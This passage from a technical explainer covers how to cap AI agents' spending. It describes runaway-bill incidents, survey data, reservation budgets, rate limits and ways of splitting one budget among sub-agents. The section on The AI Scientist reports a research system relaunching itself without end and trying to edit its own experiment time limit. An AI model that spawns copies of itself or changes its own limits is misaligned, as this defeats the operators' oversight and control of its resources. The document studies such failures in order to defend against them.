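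The operator had set some restrictions, but none capped the amount the agent could spend. The instruction about repositories did not apply to renting machines. The key's expiry date limited how long the agent could spend, but at $6,531 a day, another week would have cost about $45,700. A run budget in tokens wouldn't have helped much, because each new stack needed only a short tool call. The account's quota must have allowed at least 240 processors for the first five machines to start. A lower quota would have blocked them before they cost anything, and a concurrency limit of five machines would have blocked the duplicates.

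In Lan Tian's chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better model might well have chosen the $5 server, but it would have had the same unrestricted key, and the operator would still have had no protection if the model made a mistake.

### The accounting agent

In a second case from 2026, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to other software) in less than an hour. The calls produced about $50,000 in cloud charges, about eight times as much as in the first case, and disrupted business transactions that were under way. Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, reported the incident in *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) brought it to a wider audience and describes it as a Mandiant case study in which no attacker was involved.

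*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives more detail, which it also attributes to Mandiant's report. The agent looked for and resolved discrepancies in the accounts of a global financial-services company. When it reached a record with a corrupted empty value, its formatting tool failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. This account is second-hand and comes from an interested party, since Churchill writes for Workloft, a company that runs its own agents and promotes its methods for controlling them. None of these sources identifies the financial-services company or the model.

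The numbers work out to an average of about $3.33 per call and more than four calls a second. At $4 per million input tokens, $3.33 pays for about 830,000 tokens, which would nearly fill a one-million-token context window. Each call that large would take many seconds, so a single loop couldn't make four a second. If each took ten seconds, about 42 would have to run at once. So either many calls ran in parallel, or much of the money went to something other than model tokens, such as a paid data service.

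Retries could explain some of the volume. If three layers each make four attempts, about 235 decisions by the model could produce 15,000 calls. This is speculation about this case, but it shows why you can't tell from the number of calls how many times the agent itself decided to try again.

The charges grew by about $833 a minute, which left little time for a person to intervene. If a warning took ten minutes to reach someone who then took five minutes to stop the agent, the delay would cost $12,500. Churchill recommends checking a hard limit before every billable action, such as one that stops the agent at call 200. At the average price per call, the agent would have spent about $670 by then.

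Churchill reports that the agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases. A spending limit would have ended the loop sooner, but preventing a cheap early call from damaging a record requires narrower permissions.

### An early case from research

In 2024, agents were already starting extra work and trying to get around their limits. That August, the Japanese company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, a system in which language models proposed research ideas, wrote and ran experiments, and drafted papers about the results. The paper *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) describes several problems with it. In one run, the system wrote code that launched the system again, and the number of running processes kept growing until a person intervened. In terms of the branching model, every process started at least one more, so the tree couldn't die out by itself.

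In other runs, experiments exceeded the developers' time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Another run saved a copy of the model at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage.

The developers described these as safety problems and did not report a runaway bill from them. They had barely isolated the system from the computer it ran on. They advised users to run it in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, and to restrict its internet access and storage.

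The attempt to extend the time limit can be explained without malice. The system had to complete experiments, it could edit code, and the limit was an obstacle in that code. But a limit that the agent can change isn't a hard limit.

The AI Scientist-v2 (2025), Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist, has settings for the total number of experiments in its search and the number that run in parallel, which are effectively a lifetime limit and a concurrency limit. Sakana AI still instructs users to run the system in a controlled environment because it executes code written by a model.

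### How common overruns are

Broader collections of incidents don't show how often agents overspend. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, examined more than 7,200 publicly reported incidents and verified 344 cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026. Of these, 188 involved no outside attacker. Cyera puts runaway bills in a category for financial harm, which also includes trading agents that lost money. Cyera counts 10 cases in this category in one place and 19 in another.

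Even the higher figure is less than 6% of the 344 cases and well below the 63 overruns that Khan found. The difference probably has more to do with what each search looked for than with how agents behave. Khan looked for cost problems in software projects, while Cyera looked for damage relevant to companies, where a deleted database attracts more attention than a large bill.

A survey can include companies that never publish anything. Between 27 August and 5 September 2026, the IT services firm Cognizant (2026) surveyed 250 people who manage technology spending. All were directors or more senior, at companies in the US, UK or India with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of the respondents, 97% said an agent session at their organisation had gone beyond its expected cost or activity, and 36% said such a session had materially affected the budget or operations.

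The 97% figure is compatible with overruns being rare, because it counts every organisation that has ever had a session exceed expectations, however small the excess. If each session has an independent 1% chance of exceeding expectations, an organisation with 350 sessions has a 97% chance of at least one overrun. If the chance is 0.1%, 3,500 sessions give the same result, and large companies can run that many in a short time.

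The 36% (90 of the 250 respondents) is more informative, because an impact on the budget or operations is harder to dismiss. But Cognizant doesn't report how much money was involved, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as material. The figure also combines financial and operational effects, so it could include a session that disrupted a service without costing much.

Cognizant has a commercial interest in these results. In its article, it argues that companies need better controls and ends by promoting AI Nexus, its product for making AI costs visible and predictable. This gives the company a reason to emphasise the most striking number, though the answers may still be true.

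It also suggests a link between runaway sessions and the 72% of organisations that went over budget on their AI projects, but says this doesn't prove causation. The published percentages don't establish a correlation either, because when 97% of organisations have had a runaway session, nearly all of them will have had one whether or not they went over budget. A more useful test would compare budget overruns between the 36% with a material incident and the rest.

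Only 32% of the surveyed organisations had loop and retry breakers, the least common automated control in the survey, which stop an agent that keeps repeating itself. The other 68% may still have a run budget or an account cap, which would stop a loop once it reached the limit. But if they rely on a person acting on an alert, an agent like the accounting one could spend thousands of dollars before anyone responds. Only 46% of the organisations had a defined point at which a person steps in for most of their workflows.

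## Limits on a single call or run

A program that stops runaway loops must count some quantity and check it against a limit. Each quantity it could count tracks only part of the bill, and the timing of the check determines how far spending can exceed the limit.

### What a limit can count

Two products show the usual choices. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for building and running agents, includes a harness, which is a ready-made program that runs the agent's loop. AWS's *Observability and cost controls* lists the harness's limits and their defaults. Docker also offers a program for running agents, and Docker's *Budget* describes how to cap a run.

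| What it counts | AgentCore harness | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 75 by default | A separate setting that offers to continue when the run reaches it |
| Time | 3,600 seconds on the clock by default | Optional, counts working time only |
| Tokens | Optional, no default | Optional, no default |
| Money | No setting | Optional, no default |

AgentCore's limits apply to each invocation (one request to the agent), so ten requests can take 750 steps under the default. Docker's budgets cover a whole session, however many messages the user sends.

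The narrowest limit is a cap on the output tokens of one reply. The model vendor's servers enforce it, so, as Khan points out, the agent's own code can't bypass it. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, a cap of 5,000 tokens limits the output cost of each call to 10 cents. The cap doesn't restrict the input or the number of calls. The two-million-token call in Khan's catalogue could still have cost $8 in input under this cap. A low cap can waste money, because the vendor cuts off any reply that reaches it, and an agent that receives half a tool call usually has to send the request again.

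A step limit stops loops, but the number of steps is a poor guide to cost. The agent in the earlier loop example starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 2,000 at each step. Its input over AgentCore's default 75 steps costs about $2 with caching and $25.20 without. If each step adds 10,000 tokens instead, perhaps because the agent is reading log files, the uncached input costs $114. Khan tested step limits in three agent frameworks against a cap of about half a cent. In the worst case, spending reached 1,395% of the cap, because the model wrote long replies and the frameworks limited only the number of replies.

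Tool calls are counted separately because a model can request several in one reply. An operator can also count calls to each tool separately, which helps because ten file reads cost almost nothing, while one call to create_instance can start a GPU machine. However, a call to create_instance counts the same whether the agent asks for the smallest machine or the largest.

Time limits work best on runs that spend slowly. The accounting agent ran up its $50,000 bill in less than an hour, so AgentCore's default limit of 3,600 seconds wouldn't have stopped it. The default limit of 75 steps would probably have helped more. Even if nested retries had turned every step into 64 calls, the agent would have made at most 4,800 calls, costing about $16,000 at the incident's average price per call.

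The effect of a time limit also depends on which time it counts. Docker counts only the time agents spend working, so that a session doesn't run out while its user is reading or taking a break. This works for model calls, which cost nothing during a pause, but a rented machine continues to incur charges, and ten minutes of working time can be spread over a whole weekend. AgentCore's harness has two further time limits, which close the small virtual machine running the agent after 15 idle minutes or 8 hours in total. They don't apply to machines the agent has rented through its tools.

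Money is the most useful unit for a run budget because it reflects the prices of different tokens. On Opus 5.5, 100,000 tokens cost 2 cents as cache reads, 40 cents as ordinary input and $2 as output, but a token budget counts them all the same. The accuracy of a budget in money depends on the program's price list. If Docker has no price for a model, because the model is unknown or runs on a private server, its replies add nothing to the total, although Docker shows a warning and lets the operator enter prices by hand.

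Docker's total also covers only model replies. The email agent spent $3 on model calls and $132 on its machine, including the idle weekend, so a $5 budget on model replies would not have stopped it.

### Checking after the call

Docker compares total spending with the budget between turns. A turn already under way runs to its end, so the overshoot can be as large as the cost of that turn. In Docker's example, the run stops after using $0.0312 of a $0.0300 budget, which is 4% over. Docker recommends setting the limit a little below the amount the operator can't exceed.

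A small margin for overshoot may not be enough. Because an agent re-reads its history at every step, the call that crosses the limit is often the most expensive one so far. A turn can also include a tool call, and Docker doesn't interrupt a tool that has started. If the tool rents twenty machines, the check comes after all twenty are running.

Checking beforehand would avoid this. Nobody knows the exact price of a model call until the reply is complete, but the program can usually calculate the maximum, which is enough to enforce a hard limit.

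### Reserving the largest possible cost

A reservation works like the hold that a hotel places on a guest's credit card. The program sets aside the largest possible cost of an action before starting it and corrects the amount afterwards. For a model call, the steps are:

1. Estimate the largest cost, *r* = *p*<sub>in</sub> × *I* + *p*<sub>out</sub> × *O*. Here *I* is a high estimate of the input tokens, *O* is the output cap in the request, and the two *p*s are the prices per token.
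2. Refuse the call if *r* is more than the remaining balance.
3. Deduct *r* from the balance.
4. Send the call.
5. When the reply arrives, calculate the actual cost *c* from the reported usage and return *r* − *c* to the balance.
6. If the program can't find out what happened to the call, return nothing.

The last step is needed because the vendor may have charged any amount up to *r* even if the reply was lost, so only keeping the full reservation is safe. Khan built a small Rust library that works this way and gives no refund for a failed call.

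*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar procedure for any action an agent takes on an outside service. The software records the intended action and reserves the limited permissions it will use up, then sends the request. If a crash leaves the result unconfirmed, the software marks it as unknown and doesn't automatically resend the request. It can ask the service for a receipt if the service offers one. This matters most for requests that rent machines, because a retry can rent duplicates.

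At any moment, the original budget equals the settled costs plus the outstanding reservations plus the balance. The program never lets the balance fall below zero, so total spending can't exceed the budget if no call costs more than its reservation. Khan writes that for this to hold in practice, the estimate must cover all the input that the vendor bills, the vendor must respect the output cap and report usage truthfully, and prices must stay the same during the run.

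Suppose a run has a budget of $1.00 and uses Opus 5.5 without caching. The first call reads 40,000 tokens, and each later call reads 10,000 more. Every request caps the output at 5,000 tokens, which would cost 10 cents, but each reply uses only 1,000 tokens, which cost 2 cents.

| Call | Input tokens | Reservation | Balance during the call | Actual cost | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
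| 1 | 40,000 | $0.26 | $0.74 | $0.18 | $0.82 |
| 2 | 50,000 | $0.30 | $0.52 | $0.22 | $0.60 |
| 3 | 60,000 | $0.34 | $0.26 | $0.26 | $0.34 |
| 4 | 70,000 | $0.38 | Refused | None | $0.34 |

The run ends with 66 cents spent. The fourth call would have cost only 30 cents, so refusing it turned out to be unnecessary. Lowering the call's output cap to 2,000 tokens would have reduced its reservation to 32 cents and allowed it, though the reply might have been truncated. A program that checked spending only after each call would have reached 96 cents after the fourth call, made a fifth for 34 cents, and finished at $1.30.

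Suppose the reply to the third call never arrives. The program keeps the full 34 cents reserved, which leaves a balance of 26 cents, and refuses to repeat the call. The true bill is somewhere between 40 and 74 cents. A program that only added up the usage in completed replies would have recorded nothing for the third call and continued as if it still had 60 cents.

### How well reservation works in tests

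Khan tested the library on a retry loop from the catalogue, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a 2-cent cap. None of the library's 30 sessions went over the cap. The test also included five other controls, three that count steps or turns and two that check costs after each call. With each of these, all 30 sessions went over the cap.

These 30 sessions are weaker evidence than 30 independent successes would be, because Khan ran them at a temperature of zero, which makes a model's replies nearly identical from one run to the next. In a separate test with 160 sessions at four temperatures, no session exceeded its cap and the library blocked no call that it should have allowed.

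A four-line counter in Python, using the same estimates, also kept all 30 sessions under the cap. A developer therefore doesn't need a special library or programming language to cap a single agent's spending. The Rust version is meant to prevent mistakes when several agents share a budget.

The quality of the estimate matters more. In a Python simulation of the same method with a cruder estimate, spending reached 168% of the cap with one vendor's model and 153% with another's. The simulation refused calls in the right place but reserved too little for the calls it allowed.

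Khan also tried a cap of about half a cent, less than the estimated maximum cost of a single call. The library refused the first call in all 30 sessions, while the comparison program overspent every time. With reservation, an operator who sets a budget too low will find out immediately because the agent does nothing.

### The price of caution

The library's default method estimates tokens from the request's length in bytes. For Anthropic's models it doubles the result, because the unadjusted estimate was too low by a factor of up to 1.88 when requests contained complicated tool descriptions. Doubling leaves a margin of only about 6% in that worst case, but it makes most reservations much too large.

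Khan puts the default reservation at 4 to 6 times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the ratio of reservation to actual cost had an average of 6.20 and a median of 2.51, so a minority of calls with very large reservations pulled the average up. An adaptive estimator reduced the median to 2.11 without adding delay. Exact token counts reduced the ratio to 1.0 to 1.1, but getting them added an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

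When an agent makes one call at a time, it gets back the difference between the estimated and actual cost before the next call. If the estimate is high, the run stops with money left. The table shows how many calls a $1.00 budget allows if each one actually costs 10 cents.

| Estimate | Reservation per call | Calls allowed | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, at the average ratio | 62 cents | 4 | 60 cents |
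| Default, at the median ratio | 25 cents | 8 | 20 cents |
| Adaptive, at the median ratio | 21 cents | 8 | 20 cents |
| Exact count, at a ratio of 1.1 | 11 cents | 9 | 10 cents |

With a $10 budget, even the worst of these would allow 94 calls out of a possible 100. High estimates are therefore a problem mainly when one call takes up a large share of the budget, but also when the operator has to pay in advance. Khan calculates that a service with 1,000 sessions a day, averaging 50 cents each, would reserve $3,000 a day for $500 of actual use.

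A delay of a second or so per call adds one and a half to three minutes to a 100-step run. That is too slow for a chat assistant but hardly noticeable for an agent waiting on a training job. A program could also use the quick estimate while the balance is large and request an exact count only when the estimate would lead to a refusal.

Exact input counts can't remove all the excess in a reservation, because the length of the reply is still unknown. The worked example assumed perfect input counts, and its reservations were still 31% to 44% higher than the actual costs. The ratio of reservation to actual cost gets close to 1 only if the output cap is also close to the length of the reply.

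Prompt caching widens the gap between a call's maximum cost and its likely cost. A call that re-reads a 200,000-token history costs 4 cents if the cache is still valid and $1 if it isn't, so a program that strictly enforces the limit has to reserve $1. With 90 cents left, it would refuse a call that would most likely cost a few cents. The operator can have it reserve the likely cost instead, but spending could then exceed the limit.

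### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many models now write intermediate reasoning before they answer. The vendor charges for this text as output, even if the user never sees it. Khan warns that the output cap doesn't always limit this reasoning, and so excludes reasoning models from the library's guarantee.

In the $1.00 example, the third call reserved 34 cents. If the model had also produced 30,000 reasoning tokens outside the cap, they would have added 60 cents, bringing the call to 86 cents and the whole run to $1.26. The program would have followed every step correctly but still overspent, because its estimate left out the reasoning tokens.

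Khan recommends relying first on the vendors' own controls, which are reasoning_effort for OpenAI's models and thinking.budget_tokens for Anthropic's. The token budget is easier to use in a reservation because the program can add it to the output cap. An effort setting is a level, such as low or high, so the operator has to measure how many tokens the model uses at that level and leave a margin. Khan reports that first attempts at this calibration have been wrong by a factor of ten.

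Whether the problem arises depends on how the vendor defines the cap for a particular model. If the cap covers reasoning and visible text together, the ordinary formula still gives a safe maximum, but the model may use the whole allowance on reasoning and return no answer, and the operator still pays for the call. Running a hard question with a low cap and checking the reported usage would show which definition applies.

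### Reserving for a rented machine

Virtual machines are harder to handle because the request fixes an hourly rate but no end date, so the first step of the algorithm cannot calculate how much to reserve. The operator can solve this by setting a deletion time when the machine starts. The reservation is then the hourly rate multiplied by the hours until deletion.

For the email agent's $2-an-hour machine, a deletion time six hours ahead would require reserving $12. If the agent deleted the machine after three hours, $6 would go back to the balance. If the agent never deleted it, the machine would cost $12 rather than $132. Something other than the agent has to delete the machine at the set time, because the agent may have stopped running by then.

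This covers only the time-based charge. Even with a deletion time on every machine, the DN42 agent could have run up a bill for network traffic, which depends on how much data the machines send. If the operator can't cap such a charge, the reservation limits only part of the spending.

### Limits on the rate of requests

In August 2026, AWS added rate limits and temporal policies to AgentCore's gateway, a service that passes an agent's requests on to models and tools. The gateway applies both outside the agent's program, so the agent can't edit them the way The AI Scientist tried to edit its time limit.

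Rate limits restrict requests per second or minute, tokens per minute, and connections open at once. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* explains why an operator might need all three. A retry loop produces many requests, heavy reasoning uses many tokens, and a long research session may hold a connection open with very little traffic.

The longest window is one minute, so these limits control how fast an agent spends but not its total spending. One of AWS's example settings allows 100,000 tokens a minute. At Opus 5.5's prices, that many tokens would cost 40 cents as uncached input or $2 as output. An agent left running from 3 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday could spend between $1,584 and $7,920 without exceeding the limit. The limit would still give a person or a slower control more time to act.

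According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, the gateway counts a request's estimated input tokens against the token limit before sending it, but counts the output tokens only after the reply. Twenty simultaneous requests with 1,000 input tokens each would all be accepted under a limit of 100,000 tokens, even if each produced 10,000 output tokens and the total reached 220,000. AWS acknowledges that usage can temporarily exceed the configured rate. Microsoft says that Databricks, a data platform, reserves the full output cap as well as the input before it accepts a request, rejects the request if that would exceed the limit, and gives back what the reply doesn't use.

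In its announcement, AWS promises "cost ceilings that hold regardless of agent behavior". That is fair as far as the agent's behavior goes, but the ceilings also depend on the rate-limit service working. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* says that the gateway lets requests through if this service is unavailable. This keeps customers' applications running during a fault, but with no limit until the fault ends. A hard spending limit would have to block requests instead.

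An operator can also stop a caller by setting its rate to zero, which takes effect within 30 seconds. At the accounting agent's rate of $833 a minute, those 30 seconds would cost about $417. The operator has to name the right caller, because limits on a user don't apply to an agent that logs in under its own identity.

### Limits on sequences of actions

A temporal policy permits or forbids an action depending on what the agent did earlier in the same session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that operators write these rules in Dogwood, an open-source language that can count earlier actions, sum a value across them, or check that one happened before another. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples for a tool that transfers money. One rule allows at most three transfers in any five minutes. Another blocks any transfer that would bring the session's total within five minutes to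 3,000 or more, so an agent transferring 1,000 at a time can make only two transfers in that period.

The total includes the request being evaluated, so the gateway checks the limit before the action occurs. The window can be up to 24 hours, which is longer than a rate limit covers. But the total counts only one session's history, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. Anyone who starts a new session gets a fresh count, and AWS warns against using these rules as a hard limit on a caller who controls the identifier. The operator's software should therefore create the identifier and prevent the agent from accessing it.

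AWS also ends sessions that use the old policies when an operator adds or updates a temporal policy, and the replacement sessions start with an empty history. An operator who lowers the limit mid-run in response to heavy spending would therefore erase the record of what the agent had already spent.

Rules can refer either to requests or to completed actions, and the choice matters when an agent sends many requests at once. AWS's example of a cool-down forbids a transfer if another finished within the last minute. If an agent sends ten requests together, all ten could pass because none has finished when the gateway checks the others. A rule that counts requests would catch them.

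These policies can limit cloud jobs, but counting calls is easier than adding up their costs. A policy can only sum values from a field in the request, and Google's create_instance tool has no field for a price. An operator could forbid more than two calls to it in 24 hours, which would stop an agent from renting twenty machines but would allow two very expensive ones. To limit spending, the operator could put their own tool in front of Google's. It would accept a machine type and a deletion time, calculate the maximum cost, and pass that figure through the gateway as the amount to sum.

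## Dividing one budget among many agents

Suppose a lead agent has $5 left in its run budget and starts 20 sub-agents, each of which needs one $1 model call. All 20 read the balance at about the same moment, see $5, and send their calls. When the replies arrive, the program subtracts $20, leaving a balance of −$15 even though every sub-agent first checked that it could afford its own call.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of tasks that run in parallel. The error comes from the delay between checking the balance and recording the expense. A model call can take many seconds, and any sub-agent that checks the balance during that time gets an outdated figure. If *k* agents each make a call costing *c*, they can overspend by up to (*k* − 1)*c*, which happens when the balance covers exactly one call.

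### Why a limit on each agent doesn't limit the total

Giving every sub-agent its own limit doesn't by itself keep their total spending within a shared budget. If *n* agents may each spend *l*, together they may spend *nl*, and the total grows with every agent that the run starts. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share 10 units and each spends 6. Either purchase would be valid alone, but together they cost 12.

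Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets* describes spending limits in a commercial gateway for model calls. The default budget gives every agent a separate pool of the same size, so a default of $50 a day would let 20 agents spend $1,000 a day in total. Separate pools prevent one runaway agent from using up the others' money, but they don't cap total spending if the number of agents can grow. An agent recreated under its old name keeps its spending record, but one with a new name gets a full pool.

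The race can also occur inside a single pool. Redpanda's gateway blocks an agent's next request once the agent's recorded spending reaches the limit, but by then several other requests may already be under way. If the gateway can't read the budget or the spending data, it lets requests through.

Showing all the agents the running total isn't enough either. Heng tested teams of three agents on a task from the benchmark TeamBench that allowed each team 20 commands in total. Ordinary teams went over the limit in all five runs, and teams that could see the live count went over in four out of five. When the program around the agents refused the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20 commands, and average progress on the task didn't fall. Five runs per version are too few to tell whether showing the count helped, but the difference between five overruns and none is unlikely to be chance.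 Some overruns may not have been caused by timing, because an agent can see that all 20 commands have been used and still run another. A check outside the agents prevents both kinds of overrun.

### Three ways to enforce one total

An atomic counter checks the balance and deducts the amount in one step that no other agent can interrupt. The program usually does this with a lock. An agent takes the lock, reserves the maximum cost of its call if the balance covers it, and releases the lock before sending the call. In the opening example, five sub-agents would reserve $1 each and the other 15 would be refused. Settled spending plus outstanding reservations then never exceeds the budget. The deduction has to come before the call, because a program that locked only the check would still let all 20 sub-agents through, one after another.

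Another method is to split the budget among the agents. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that controls which tools an agent can use at each stage of a task and gives it a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. When a parent agent hands work to a child agent, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. The amount spent plus the amount the agents still hold therefore equals the original budget. No agent needs to track what its siblings are doing, because they can't spend its allowance. The library also forbids giving a child an unlimited allowance of any resource that is limited for its parent, so a parent with $5 can't start a child with no dollar limit.

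Zhang's Agent libOS charges each action to the agent that took it and to all of that agent's ancestors, so each counter covers one agent and every agent below it. The software can refuse an action that would push any of the charged counters over its limit, which prevents an agent and its descendants from together spending more than that agent's limit.

Ancestor accounting still needs reservations, which Zhang distinguishes from preflight checks. A preflight check rejects an action that can't fit in the budget but sets nothing aside, so twenty simultaneous checks could all pass, as in the opening example. Agent libOS therefore reserves the maximum number of tokens before each model call. Its counters measure resources such as calls, tokens and processor time, so an operator who wanted a limit in money would have to add prices.

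### The same tree under splitting and ancestor accounting

Suppose a root agent has $20 and starts two agents, A and B. A starts A1 and A2, and B starts B1 and B2. Under splitting, the root keeps $2 and gives $9 each to A and B. Each of them then keeps $1 and gives $4 to each of the two agents it started.

With ancestor accounting, the operator could instead set limits of $12 each for A and B and $6 for each of their children. The limits for A and B add up to $24, but this is safe because the root's counter stops the whole tree at $20.

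The root now spends $1, A1 and A2 each try to make five $1 calls, B1 spends $4 and B2 spends $3.

| Agent | Allowance under splitting | Spent under splitting | Branch limit under ancestor accounting | Branch total under ancestor accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | $2 | $1 | $20 | $18 |
| A | $1 | $0 | $12 | $10 |
| A1 | $4 | $4 | $6 | $5 |
| A2 | $4 | $4 | $6 | $5 |
| B | $1 | $0 | $12 | $7 |
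| B1 | $4 | $4 | $6 | $4 |
| B2 | $4 | $3 | $6 | $3 |

Splitting the budget stops A1 and A2 one call short, so the tree has spent $16. The root, A, B and B2 each have $1 left. If B2 now tries to start a $3 job, it can't pay for it, although the tree as a whole has $4 left.

Under ancestor accounting, the tree has spent $18. The $3 job would bring B2 to $6 and B to $10, both within their limits, but it would bring the root to $21, so the software refuses it. A $2 job would go through and use the last of the budget.

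Splitting guarantees B2 its $4 whatever the other agents do. Under ancestor accounting, A's branch could spend $12 before B's agents start, leaving them at most $8. Ancestor accounting also has to update the root's counter on every charge, which could slow down a large fleet. A system can combine the two methods. For example, when Agent libOS restores a saved group of agents as a copy, it reserves the group's budget against the current parent's.

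A single shared counter can produce uneven shares too. Khan ran four sub-agents at once on a shared pool of 5 cents, using a Rust agent framework called Rig. They spent 4 of the 5 cents, but one sub-agent made 11 of the 23 calls and another made only 2.

### Khan's delegation experiment

Khan also reproduced the race condition. In the careless version, a Python program checked the balance before each call and recorded the cost afterwards. Three sub-agents shared a cap of 0.06 cents, and each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 that cost 0.023 cents, so the cap covered two calls but not three. Spending exceeded the cap in all 30 trials.

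Python switched to another sub-agent whenever one was waiting for a reply, so all three checked the balance before any of them had recorded a cost. This could happen without the sub-agents running at exactly the same time.

None of the disciplined versions went over budget in any of their 30 trials. Khan gives the number of these versions as three in the abstract but lists four in the results.

| Version | Cap (cents) | Calls allowed per trial | Average spending (cents) | Trials over the cap |
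|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 0.060 | 3 | 0.069 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, locked counter | 0.060 | 1 | 0.023 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, split budget | 0.100 | 3 | 0.069 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, locked counter | 0.060 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 of 30 |

These zeros aren't equally informative. With a cap of 0.1 cents, the careless version would have stayed within budget too. The locked Rust counter used a much shorter prompt, so even three calls would have cost only about 0.003 cents. The split version with the lower cap refused every call. Only the locked Python counter allowed any calls under a cap that three calls would have exceeded. The experiment is therefore a good demonstration of how the race happens, which is how Khan presents it, but it doesn't measure how often real systems overspend.

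The careless version overspends only if the three calls together cost more than the cap. When Khan varied the cap, this version overspent at 0.05 and 0.06 cents but not at 0.069 or 0.1. A developer who tests such a program with a large budget won't notice the bug.

The locked counters were also stricter than necessary. They reserved 0.031 cents per call, so two reservations would have exceeded the cap by 0.002 cents. If the Python version had made the refused sub-agents wait for the first call to settle, the balance would have risen to 0.037 cents, enough for a second call.

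### How a compiler can reject the careless version

In Rust, each value normally has one owner at a time. Passing a value to another part of the program can transfer ownership, and the compiler then rejects any further use by the previous owner. Khan's library treats a budget as this kind of value and provides no way to copy it. Spending from a budget uses up the old value and returns a new one with the remainder. Splitting a budget also uses up the old value and returns two smaller budgets.

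The careless program tries to give the same budget to three sub-agents. With Khan's type, the first sub-agent takes ownership of the budget, so the line that gives it to the second won't compile. The compiler also rejected three short programs that Khan wrote with this kind of mistake. One shared a budget between two children, one tried to copy a budget, and one used the parent's budget after splitting it.

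A correctly locked counter also prevents two agents from spending the same money. But if a programmer forgets the lock, the Python program still runs and may overspend, whereas the equivalent mistake in Rust stops the program from compiling. Catching the mistake this early is useful in a large project that many people edit, but none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust. The compiler also can't check whether the cost estimates are right, and any code with permission to create a new budget can still add money that the operator never approved.

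### Concordat's early bugs

An early version of Concordat (0.0.3) mistakenly accepted negative amounts when splitting a budget. A parent with $20 that gave its child −$10 would have ended up with $30. The two allowances would still have added up to $20, so a test that checked only the total would have passed.

In that version, the programs that ran the agents also ignored an exhausted dollar budget, so an agent could have kept working after its money ran out. Sikaroudi fixed both bugs in version 0.0.4. The programs still don't have model prices, so the developer's application has to record the dollar amounts, and the dollar limit doesn't cover any charge the application leaves out.

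Both are ordinary programming errors that tests can catch. One test would try negative and infinite allowances, and another would set each kind of limit to zero in turn and confirm that the run stops. A third should start many agents at once with a cap below their combined cost, because the race won't show up otherwise. Khan's library avoids the negative-amount bug by storing budgets as a type of number that can't be negative. Concordat now has 59 automated tests, but Sikaroudi's published experiments don't show how well the budgets work in use, because they examine whether agents get a customer's consent before changing a booking.

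### Idle money and refunds

The main drawback of splitting a budget is that it can leave money with agents that don't need it, or in amounts too small to use. If *n* agents share a budget *B* equally and each call requires a reservation *r*, no agent can make a call when *B*/*n* is less than *r*. In the opening example, each of the 20 sub-agents would get 25 cents, so none could make its $1 call. A shared counter would have allowed five calls. Khan's split version with the lower cap refused everything for the same reason, because each child had 0.02 cents and needed 0.031.

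Refunds recover some of this money. In an example program, Khan has the parent wait for its child to finish and then add the child's unspent budget to its own. But a child that waits two hours for a training job keeps its budget until the job ends. If a program discards a child's budget, the run can no longer spend that money. Khan accepts this risk because it can only lead to underspending.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a more complete system for dividing and returning budgets. It cites a four-agent research system with no budget limit, in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. In the proposed system, every agent has a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, permitted tools, resources, time limit, and conditions for success and for stopping. A lead agent can issue contracts to other agents, but the total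 resources in those contracts can't exceed its own.

Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget and dividing the rest in one of three ways: equally, in proportion to the expected difficulty of each task, or according to what the agents request, with a cap on requests. The proportional share of agent *j* is

*b*<sub>*j*</sub> = (*B* − *R*) × *w*<sub>*j*</sub>/Σ*w*<sub>*k*</sub>,

where *R* is the reserve, *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the weight for that agent's task, and the sum covers all the agents' weights. With a $20 budget, a $2 reserve and weights of 3, 2 and 1, the agents get $9, $6 and $3. If the first finishes after spending $5, its unused $4 joins the reserve, and the other two can draw on a pool of $6.

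The system's main test of delegation used three agents, which researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. Ye and Tan report that, over 50 topics, the agents' allocations never added up to more than the total budget of 100,000 tokens. However, in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. If the other two had been allocated the remaining 60,000 and had used all of it, the run would have reached 116,000. Total spending can therefore exceed the budget even when the allocations are correct.

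The software checks usage between actions, so a single call can exceed the budget, as Ye and Tan acknowledge. In Khan's comparison, Agent Contracts didn't overspend when it checked each call in advance, but the developer has to make sure it checks every call.

### Budgets across machines and providers

An ordinary lock coordinates only the agents within one running program. If an operator spreads a fleet over ten machines and each machine enforces its own $100 limit, the fleet can spend $1,000. Limits at different providers add up in the same way. A $100 cap at each of two model vendors and a cloud provider allows $300 in total, and none of the three companies knows what the others have charged.

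Enforcing one spending limit across many agents requires a central service that holds the balance and either approves each paid action or lends out part of the balance in advance. Khan outlines a service in which each agent's program borrows an amount for a limited time and reports what it spent. Khan leaves the full implementation and testing for future work.

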